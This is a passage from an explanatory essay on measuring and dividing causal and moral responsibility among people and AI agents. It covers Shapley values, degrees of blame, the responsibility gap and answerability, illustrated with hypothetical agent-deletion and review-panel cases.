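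It also ignores how much each party did. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100. They suggest giving each act a weight, so that a party's degree is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other acts that would have to change. Their numbers don't quite work, because they let the porch carry 999 pounds and give each person 1/2. Either person could then have saved the porch by staying away, so both should get 1, with or without weights. If the porch instead gives way at 100 pounds, the example works as intended, and each person gets 1/2 without weights, while the weighted shares are 9/10 and 1/10.

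### Averaging contributions

Anyone who needs the shares to add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Let v(S) be 1 if the harm would have happened with only the parties in the set S acting as they did and everyone else acting properly, and 0 otherwise. Let the parties join S one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one party's arrival changes v from 0 to 1. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its arrival does this.

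For n parties, the general formula for party i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list the properties that recommend it:

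- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Invariance: a party that never adds anything gets 0.
- Contribution monotonicity: a party's share depends only on what it adds to each set, and doesn't fall when those additions grow.

The Shapley value is the only method with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, and it also has invariance. Shapley's proof relied on a different axiom, additivity, under which the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each game. Braham and van Hees (*Degrees of Causation*, 2009) object that combining two situations produces a new causal structure, so there is no reason to expect the old shares to add up to the new ones. Their objection seems right, but the proof from monotonicity doesn't need additivity.

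In the handover case, the loss needs all three parties, so whoever joins last completes it. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. In the vote case, whoever joins second completes the release. Each reviewer is second in two of the six orders, so each also gets 1/3. In the approval case, the two parties get 1/2 each.

So the Shapley value treats a harm that needed every contributor the same as a harm with one contributor to spare, and the reviewer loses the information that the degree of responsibility gave. But it separates the two elections that the degree could not. The lone voter gets 1, and each of the hundred winning voters in the other election gets 1/100 if those voters are the contributors. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition based on the Shapley value for this reason.

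Researchers who study groups of AI agents mostly start from the Shapley value. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the "canonical starting point" for allocating contributions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it where outcomes depend partly on chance, and proves that an agent's share doesn't fall when its influence rises. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets of agents doubles with every added agent. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version, due to Robert Aumann and Shapley, which keeps the axioms in populations more than a thousand times larger than earlier work had reported. Shapley's method is unique only for someone who accepts the axioms, though *Who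 Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls it "the unique fair division rule". The efficiency axiom is a strong one, because it assumes a fixed amount of responsibility to hand out.

### Adding reviewers and splitting agents

Parties who know the formula will try to lower their numbers. The easiest way is to add a reviewer, which can lower every reviewer's numbers without anyone behaving better. If a fourth agent also approves the release and the threshold stays at two, reviewer 1's vote matters only after two others refuse, so every degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and every Shapley share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. With ten approving reviewers, each degree is 1/9 and each share is 1/10.

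The dilution also moves responsibility between groups. Suppose the agent that proposed the release also counts as a party. With three approving reviewers, the proposing agent's Shapley share is 1/2 and the reviewers split the other 1/2. With four, the proposing agent's share rises to 3/5 and the reviewers' combined share falls to 2/5. A company that supplies reviewing agents could therefore lower its total share by supplying one more agent that approves everything.

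Splitting an agent works differently. Take a harm that needed both a user's instruction and an AI agent's action. Each has a Shapley share of 1/2. Now describe the agent as two modules, one that plans and one that carries out the plan, both necessary. There are three necessary parties, and the user's share drops to 1/3, although the user did the same thing and the software ran the same way. The user's degree of responsibility stays at 1. (Whether people's own judgments of blame shift in the same way is a question for experiments, covered later.)

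| Situation | Degree of each party | Shapley share of each party |
|---|---|---|
| Handover case | 1 | 1/3 |
| Vote case | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Vote case with a fourth approval | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| User and one agent, both necessary | 1 | 1/2 |
| User and two modules, all necessary | 1 | 1/3 |

The degree can change, though, when the same case is described differently. If two copies of one model each have a degree of 1/2, counting them as a single party with two votes gives that party a degree of 1.

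The usual fix is to group the modules under the organisation that controls them. Guillermo Owen's 1977 value does this by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. With the two modules in one group, there are four such orders. The user comes last in two and gets 1/2 again, while each module comes last in one and gets 1/4.

Owen's value takes the groups as given, but in a chain of AI agents the parties often disagree about the grouping. If both agents in the handover case are grouped with the developer of their model, the deployer and the developer get 1/2 each. If the agents are grouped with the deployer, who runs them and chose their access, the deployer gets everything. The result then depends more on the contracts and the configuration than on the arithmetic. A company could also change the shares by moving a module into a subsidiary that counts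 as a separate group.

Grouping also treats the members as if they acted as a unit. In the vote case, if the two copies of one model form a group and reviewer 3 is left outside, the group has enough votes to release without help, so each copy gets 1/2 and reviewer 3 falls from 1/3 to 0. That might be acceptable if the copies always make the same mistakes. But if they sometimes disagree, reviewer 3's vote was a real safeguard, and its supplier shouldn't escape responsibility because the other two share an owner.

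Braham and van Hees propose the opposite repair, a measure that builds on the NESS test. For each party, it counts the sufficient sets in which that party's act is necessary, then divides by the sum of these counts for all parties. Three people who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, when two would have been enough, get 1/3 each, as the reviewers do under Shapley. In another example, three firms each dump enough toxin to kill the fish in a river, and each gets 1/3. If firm 1 then buys firm 3 and dumps both firms' toxin, counting firms would give 1/2 to each of the two that remain. Braham and van Hees find this counterintuitive, because the river receives the same poison as before. They count acts instead, so firm 1 gets 2/3.

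Counting acts stops a merger from shifting responsibility onto firm 2, but it brings back the problem of the split agent, because two modules performing two necessary acts leave the user with 1/3. Each dumping in the river case was wrong in its own right, whereas splitting a program into a planner and an executor doesn't add a second wrong. An investigator who counts failings that someone should have avoided, rather than components, can give firm 1 2/3 in the river case and the user 1/2 in the software case. The investigator needs a view about duties before counting, as was also true for ranking normal situations.

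### Agents that act in sequence

Agents usually act many times, and a review may concern how a team performs in general. Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 study divides a shortfall among the agents: the difference between the best result they could expect to achieve together and the result they can expect from their actual behaviour. For each set of agents, it calculates how much that set could have improved the result while everyone else carried on as before.

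They add a property called performance monotonicity, which requires that, with the others' behaviour fixed, an agent should not get more blame for behaviour that does as well or better. The Shapley value doesn't have this property. Suppose two agents must restore ten database tables. If the first supplies an index and the second runs an automatic restore, they recover all ten. Without the index, the automatic restore recovers none. The second agent can instead work by hand and recover one table, with or without an index. In this example, the first agent supplies no index.

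If the second agent runs the automatic restore anyway, the shortfall is ten tables. Correcting the second agent before the first gains one table, and correcting it after the first gains nothing, so its Shapley share averages ½. If the second agent works by hand, the shortfall is only nine, but both agents would have to change to improve the result, so each gets 4½. The second agent's share of the blame is therefore nine times as large when it makes the best of the first agent's failure.

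Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The conflict appears if we change the example so that working by hand recovers nothing. If the second agent runs the automatic restore, changing its behaviour would never help, so under invariance it gets 0. If it works by hand, under efficiency and symmetry it gets half of the ten-table shortfall. But the two choices perform equally badly, so performance monotonicity requires that the agent get the same blame in both cases.

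Their alternative, average participation, relaxes the efficiency requirement. It takes the improvement each set of agents could have made, divides it equally among the members whose participation changes the result of at least one set, and averages over all the sets. In the handover case, each party gets 1/3. In the vote case, each reviewer gets 4/21, for a total of 4/7, because four of the seven possible sets of reviewers could have stopped the release. The measure thus distinguishes the two cases without assigning more blame than there is harm. But it leaves 3/7 of the release unassigned, which rules it out for compensation, and adding a fourth approving reviewer lowers the total to 1/3.

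The researchers tested several methods in simulations. In one, an agent moved across a grid with hazards while a second agent could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent relied on its own estimate of how often the first agent made mistakes. Average participation gave the second agent the least blame when this estimate was accurate, but the Shapley value did not. An overseer could therefore reduce its blame under Shapley by misjudging the agent it oversees, which is a problem for a measure meant to encourage good oversight.

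In another simulation, four agents all made the same wrong choice, and the researchers varied how many had to change. Blaming each agent for what it could have fixed alone assigned too much blame when one change was enough, and none when two were needed. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but weights every set equally, also assigned too much blame when two changes were needed. The researchers then added uncertainty about how the agents behaved, which investigators usually face. Calculating Shapley shares from the best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, more so as uncertainty grew. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this, but left more of the shortfall unassigned.

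The 2022 study by Triantafyllou and colleagues deals with single outcomes in settings where each agent sees only part of the situation. To define a cause, it starts with a smallest set of actions that, if all changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario as in the real one. Otherwise, the study treats the action as a circumstance that the investigator has to change.

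Triantafyllou and colleagues give a variation on the story of the bodyguard and the assassin. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed, the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that the cause and the changed circumstances together contain nothing superfluous, which rules out the bodyguard's choice as a cause. The same reasoning would protect a deployer who blocks one route to its records if an agent notices the block and takes another route.

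Their other concern is that an agent can lower its own degree by being persistent. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have done so a moment later if he hadn't already. Preventing the death requires changing both actions, so his degree on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/2. It would be 1 if he had been willing to try only once. This is a practical problem because software agents often retry failed commands. An agent that would have attempted a deletion twice should not get a lower degree than one that would have given up after one attempt.

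Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving an agent's own backup actions out of the count. For each cause, let m be the number of the agent's actions in the cause, and let k be the total number of actions in the cause plus the number of other agents' actions in the changed circumstances. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of m/k over all the causes. The assassin's degree is now 1 in either version. Because the average includes every cause, it also takes into account how many ways the agent had of changing the outcome, which is not reflected in Chockler and Halpern's measure.

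In the Goofspiel experiments, two agents bid cards for prizes against two opponents. The researchers found 19 combinations of small changes that would have won the agents a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw. The larger share of responsibility for that same game moved from one agent to the other as the researchers included more information in the weights, such as how many alternative cards would have worked and how much each would have gained. The researchers knew every agent's decision rule and searched every alternative for causes up to a limited size, in games of at most eight rounds. An investigator with a few thousand log entries from language models doesn't know the agents' decision rules and can't search every alternative.

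### Whether causation comes in degrees

Since the measures disagree so often, some philosophers doubt that there is any quantity for them to measure. In a test case from Braham and van Hees, a committee approves a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Counting only sufficient sets with no spare members gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, which is absurd, since member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore prefer to count every sufficient set in which a member is necessary, which gives shares of 11/23 and 3/23. The Shapley value gives 3/5 and 1/10. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives everyone 1/3, because each member's vote becomes decisive only after two other votes change.

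Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, argues that such conflicts have no principled solution. A cause might count as larger because it came closer to being enough for the effect, or closer to being indispensable. In a bean dish, the black beans are a large ingredient that other beans could have replaced, while the cilantro is a small one that nothing could replace. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall. The test cases fit this argument well. A reviewer in the vote case supplied one of the two approvals needed, so the reviewer came closer to being enough than a party in the handover case, who supplied one of three necessary steps, but only the party in the handover case was indispensable. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns more responsibility to the indispensable party, and the Shapley value is the same for both.

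Alex Kaiserman takes a position in between, which *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) sets out and then rejects. In his view, causes bring about an effect collectively, as Alice and Bob might together surround a tree. Alice can contribute more to the surrounding than Bob, though she can't surround the tree more than he does. Likewise, one event can contribute more to the causing than another without being more of a cause. This view removes an oddity of language but leaves open what contributing more consists of.

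Baron and colleagues think we don't need to decide which party was "more of a cause". The facts we would use to decide that, such as how much pollution a party released or how indispensable it was, can justify a larger share directly. They call this cutting out the middleman. In their bankruptcy example, one director loses a company a million dollars through mild carelessness, and another loses it a hundred thousand through gross negligence. A court can look at the sums and the negligence, and it learns nothing more by asking who was more of a cause.

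Baron and colleagues also argue that no overall degree of causation could exist. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn every pattern of individual rankings into one complete ranking while meeting three modest conditions: an option ahead on every ranking comes out ahead overall, the order of two options doesn't depend on a third, and no single ranking always decides. Baron and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each respect in which one cause can outrank another as a separate ranking. The argument is strongest where the respects have no common unit, as with sufficiency and necessity. Where they do, as with two losses in dollars, one can add them.

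Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful without there being one correct measure. They discuss a map of the causes of obesity that has 108 factors and about 300 links, too many to help anyone choose where to act. Reviewers of a large agent system face the same problem, so a measure of what one repair would have achieved is useful to them even if it settles nothing else. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Sara Bernstein, another philosopher in this debate, considers a theory of causal degrees essential for understanding what causation adds to moral responsibility. Illari and colleagues report that she nevertheless gives reasons to doubt that the metaphysics of causation can supply the differences that morality needs.

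Braham and van Hees, who defend degrees of causation, also accept that responsibility can differ from causal share. In one case, a junior officer orders the unlawful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overridden the order, stands by and says nothing. Their measure gives the two officers equal causal shares, but they hold the senior officer more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

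The gap matters most for overdetermined harms. If the release had needed all three approvals, each reviewer in the vote case would have had a degree of 1 for exactly the same conduct. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility when someone else's wrong also caused the injury. This makes sense because approving a harmful release is no less of a failure when a colleague fails too. The extra approval reduces only what correcting any one reviewer would have achieved.

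## Blameworthiness, and whether an AI agent can have any

In the handover case, the second agent deleted the records because the first agent had told it something false. On the causal measures, the second agent's degree of responsibility is 1 and its Shapley share is 1/3, the same as if it had known the records were live and deleted them anyway. Blame also depends on what each party believed and what else it could have done. Philosophers call these the epistemic condition (the knowledge condition of the first section) and the control condition.

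### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern bring in belief by taking an average. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that a party could have expected its act to have. One lists the situations the party thought possible before it acted, works out its degree of responsibility in each, and weights each by the probability the party gave it:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

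They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks could have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

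Suppose the second agent in the handover case thought the false statement was 98 per cent likely to be true. The deletion order would have done no harm if the statement were true, but would have been necessary for the loss if it were false, making the agent's degree of responsibility 1. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.02. If it had known the records were live, its degree of blame would have been 1.

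The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If he didn't know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the medical literature documents this side effect, so he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. If we use the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used a party's actual beliefs, the beliefs it should have had, and its beliefs after the event.

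An investigator can often read the exact message that a software agent received, but can't tell from the log how far the agent should have trusted an unchecked report from another agent. If 80 per cent trust would have been reasonable, the receiving agent's degree of blame rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

This measure still leaves out the agent's alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say there is no question that Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had done it.

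### The rise in risk, discounted by cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a party did with what it could have done instead. For an act a and an alternative a′, let

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′))

This is how much more likely the act made the harm. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

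B(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, which can include effort, time, emotional strain and danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. A party's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of B over all its alternatives. The formula discounts for cost to handle cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. We don't usually blame Bob for his choice, even though it determined whether Tom died.

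To apply this to the deployer in the handover case, suppose it had three options, with these invented figures:

| Option | Chance of losing live records | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents a password that opens everything | 10% | $0 |
| Set up a password for test copies only | 1% | $2,000 |
| Use no agents and have staff do the work | 0% | $40,000 |

The deployer chose the first option. Let N be $50,000. Compared with restricting the password, the deployer's blameworthiness is 0.09 × 48,000/50,000, or about 0.086. Compared with using no agents, it is 0.10 × 10,000/50,000, or 0.02. Its degree of blameworthiness is the higher figure, about 0.086, and its failing was leaving the password unrestricted.

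If N is $500,000 instead, the two figures are about 0.090 and 0.092. The total barely changes, but the deployer's main failing is now that it used agents at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, and in this case it determines the main criticism of the deployer.

The deployer caused a serious loss through an avoidable mistake but scores only 0.086, because the formula measures a change in probability. Even if the restricted password had been free, the score would have been only 0.09. The severity of the harm does not affect the score unless the modeller chooses a larger N for worse harms. The score is useful for comparing parties or options, but it is not a share of the damages.

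The modeller can use the probabilities a party should have assigned instead of the ones it did assign. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this because they don't want to excuse a driver who has had several beers and thinks he can drive safely. Similarly, a deployer that never checked what its password gave access to might have put the risk at zero, but it should be judged by the probability it would have reached after reading its own access settings and some reports of earlier incidents.

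Blameworthiness in this sense concerns one outcome at a time. Under the formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for that one death, although most people think the choice reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome, and by that test nobody in the handover case intended to lose live records.

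### When everyone expects the others to fail

The formula works poorly for groups. In the vote case, suppose each reviewer thinks that each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of approving, independently. If a reviewer approves, the chance of release is 99 per cent. If it refuses, the chance is still 81 per cent, so its blameworthiness is at most 0.18. If all three reviewers are certain that the others will approve, each has a blameworthiness of 0. Their beliefs weren't unreasonable, since everyone did approve. Under the formula, every member of a panel with a reputation for approving everything would therefore escape blame.

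Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from the same problem among a hundred fishermen, where overfishing by any ten destroys the stock and each expects at least ten others to overfish. They first work out each group's blameworthiness from how much its members could have lowered the chance of harm by coordinating, discounted by the burden of doing so. The group is highly blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but nobody is very blameworthy if they share no language, because coordination would then be very hard. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members.

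In the vote case, suppose any two reviewers could easily have agreed to refuse. Then any group of two or three has a blameworthiness of about 1, a lone reviewer has 0, and each reviewer's share is 1/3. But reviewing agents often can't contact one another. If only the deployer could have changed how the panel worked, and could have done so easily, then every group that includes the deployer has a blameworthiness of about 1 and every other group has 0, so the deployer gets the whole share. This seems right to me, given who could have acted. The causal measures could not have produced this result, because the equation for the vote case doesn't include the deployer.

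Friedenberg and Halpern also work through an example in which a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each other member had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. On these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote cost only 500, hers would rise to 0.120. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes would still have a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

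Each member's figure uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the figures don't have to add up to any single total. Shares that do add up require one set of beliefs and costs for everybody. Friedenberg and Halpern also concede that it may be impossible to describe in full how a group could have coordinated, so they assign costs directly to the possible results. This is practical, but whoever sets those costs largely determines how much blame is assigned.

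A stricter approach, in Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), drops degrees of blameworthiness and counts a party or coalition as blamable only if it knew how to prevent the harm. A reviewer who expects two other approvals doesn't know how to stop the release alone, and so isn't individually blamable. Taken literally, though, the test makes the second agent in the handover case blamable, because it knew that not ordering a deletion would leave the records in place, even though it didn't know there was anything to prevent.

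### Conditions for AI systems

Beckers wrote a definition of responsibility specifically for AI systems. A system is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: its act resulted from the correct operation of its program.
- Causation: the act caused the outcome, under the counterfactual NESS test.
- Knowledge: it believed that some other act would have made the outcome less likely, or equally likely but with a lower chance of its own act being a cause.

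The second half of the knowledge condition deals with groups. If two assassins shoot, each certain that the other will, neither raises the probability of the death, so neither is responsible on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Braham and van Hees avoid it by asking whether the party kept down their chance of *causing* the harm. But this test fails in a case Beckers constructs, where an assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will set off a bomb, and turns on a second switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, this lowers the chance that his choice is a cause from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. He is clearly responsible, so Beckers considers the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it to break ties.

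In the vote case, a reviewer that is certain the other two will approve can't prevent the release, but it could avoid being one of the causes by refusing. All three reviewers are therefore responsible. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the rise in the probability of the outcome plus α times the rise in the probability of causing it, where the modeller chooses α. For the reviewer that is certain of the other votes, the degree is exactly α.

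The second agent in the handover case is responsible unless it was completely certain that the false statement was true. It's hard to establish whether a language model was that certain. An investigator can ask the model how confident it is, or rerun it many times and count how often it checks the report, but neither method clearly measures a belief.

The control condition is also so weak that any working program meets it, including a thermostat's. Beckers acknowledges this and treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on costs and on whether the outcome was good or bad. So an AI agent can meet all three conditions without deserving blame. The definition is probably more useful to a developer, who could train or program a system to avoid becoming responsible for harm in this sense.

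Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, judge an AI system by a standard it should have met rather than by what it believed. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They call an error avoidable if a human working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. The human is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for all other errors.

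Qi and colleagues tested this rule on 5,863 chest X-rays, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. The "doctor" is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Flagging the other 83 inevitable errors would have changed nothing, but Qi and colleagues still assign them to the AI and the designers, since a responsible system should ask for help when help might reduce the risk. An incident reviewer would want to know about those 83 cases, but a court probably couldn't award damages for them, because the failure to flag made no difference to the patient. Where an agent refers every command to a human, as in the approval case, the rule assigns every error to the human, however little that person could see.

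### The argument for a responsibility gap

All these measures can return a low number for everyone. Some philosophers think AI systems make this a general problem. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to autonomous weapons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system's own act brought about the harm.
2. No human could foresee or control that act.
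3. People are responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
4. A machine cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of an ordinary machine from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator how it will behave. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can transfer control in this way for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation.

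Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime: the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. He rejects the designers because they built the weapon to make its own choices, the officer because those choices were not the officer's, and the machine because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

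The first premise is true of the handover case, but it proves less than it seems to, because the deployer also helped cause the harm by granting access.

The second premise is the weak one. Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted this elevator's behaviour on this day, but people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only in general terms. A driver who speeds past a school can be responsible for hitting a child without having known which child might run out. Matthias himself argues that systems that learn by trial and error unavoidably make errors. If so, anyone who installs one can foresee that it will make some. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without adequate warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. I think it is central to the question of responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula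 requires only a probability, and the deployer in the worked example was blameworthy without having predicted anything in particular.

The same goes for control. The deployer could control which databases the password opened, even though it could not control what the second agent would order. A gap remains where the best available estimate of the risk was close to zero, or where everyone took every reasonable precaution and the harm happened anyway. Matthias's comparison with a remotely controlled Mars vehicle fits these cases. If a technician on Earth steers the vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

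The fourth premise is still the majority view. Buddeberg (2026) reports in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers think AI systems lack the freedom, higher-level intentions and ability to act for reasons that responsibility requires. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the military version of this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

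The best argument that AI agents can deserve blame is that current agents change course when someone gives them a reason, and can explain or apologise for what they did. If blame is mainly a way to get a party to behave better, correcting an agent looks a little like blaming it. But a developer can retrain a model without supposing that it deserved anything, and a fluent apology doesn't show that the agent understood that what it did was wrong. I doubt this matters much for apportioning responsibility, because even if an agent could deserve blame, the deployer would still have handed over the wrong password.

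### Many people responsible at once

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to too many responsible people, not too few. He is concerned with answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what they did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they causally contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

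Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who takes every care but by bad luck runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them at least an acknowledgement and an account of what happened. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver's reason to avoid hitting anyone is now a reason to answer to the family.

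Many people meet both conditions when an AI system does harm. For an autonomous car, Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. The size of their contribution doesn't matter, and he quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Overdetermination doesn't matter either, so if two people each do enough to cause a crash, both are fully responsible. Someone whose backup system would have caused the crash but never came into play is not.

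This conflicts with the Shapley value, whose efficiency axiom assumes there is a fixed total to divide. The two are compatible if the Shapley value is used to divide damages, which must add up to the loss, and the other view is used to decide who owes an explanation, which has no total to divide. In the vote case, the people who set up each of the three reviewing agents can all owe a full explanation, even if each pays a third of the damages.

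Kiener admits that abundance brings a dilemma, because calling everyone to account is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can help by volunteering, because someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable. I think selecting people by their degree of responsibility would be more dependable, since a selection isn't arbitrary if it follows a relevant difference. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with a higher degree of responsibility first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure could set the order, starting with whoever could have reduced the risk most with the least burden. In the handover case, on the figures above, that would probably be whoever chose the password.

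One objection is that an explanation isn't blame, so there may still be a gap in blame. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if blame is needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody calls that a responsibility gap. He thinks that if there is a fair practice of answering for harm, those who believe in the gap have to show why we would also need blame. If the answers reveal that someone was at fault, we can still blame them. This seems convincing for accidents in which everyone took care, but it is less reassuring for victims, who may get many sincere explanations without any compensation.

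### Answering for the choice to deploy

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

A company could do the same by having an executive sign for each agent that can delete live records. The main benefit would come before any harm, because an executive who has to sign is likely to ask what the password gives access to. The signer's standing matters a great deal, because asking a junior engineer to sign would create a liability sink. A signature settles who will answer for a harm and perhaps who will pay, but it doesn't settle who did wrong, so it can't make someone blameworthy for a freak accident.

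Sparrow's own conclusion supports this. If it is wrong to deploy a machine when nobody can be held responsible for what it does, then whoever deploys one does something wrong, and we can blame them for deploying it, even if not for the particular killing.

Buddeberg thinks responsibility shouldn't stop at individual liability. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that people in large systems excuse themselves by saying they didn't know, they were working for someone else, or they couldn't have changed anything alone. Each excuse may be true of the person who offers it. Buddeberg proposes a shared responsibility to keep examining how people develop and use AI, and to justify it to those it affects. This responsibility is too general to settle how to divide the cost of a lost database, but it covers bad practices that a whole industry shares.

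### Blame of AI as evidence

After an incident, people often blame the AI itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, hold that AI systems can't be responsible, but that it is a mistake to dismiss such blame as scapegoating. They treat it as diagnostic information and distinguish three kinds:

- Ignorance ("I don't know how it works") suggests that the system is not transparent enough.
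- Diminished control ("I couldn't change what it decided") suggests that the design has taken authority away from people who should have it.
- Condemnation ("it should never allow that to happen") suggests that the system has crossed a moral or safety boundary.

Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over the algorithm nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that the algorithm denied care physicians had approved, and that the company knew 90 per cent of its decisions were wrong but counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the decisions. Even if a patient who says "the algorithm cut me off" is mistaken about who is responsible, they may be right that no person seemed able to overrule it.

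Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they don't test whether the kind of complaint reliably matches the kind of failure. The match may be unreliable because people can only complain about what they can see. In the handover case, the deployer's customers would see that an AI deleted their records but would know nothing about the password, so their complaints couldn't point to it. Blame of this sort is a good reason to start an investigation, but it can't adequately replace one.

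### What an agent's share can mean

The Shapley value gives the two agents in the handover case a combined 2/3 of the responsibility. They can't pay, and nobody can punish them in any ordinary sense. Their share can still mean two things.

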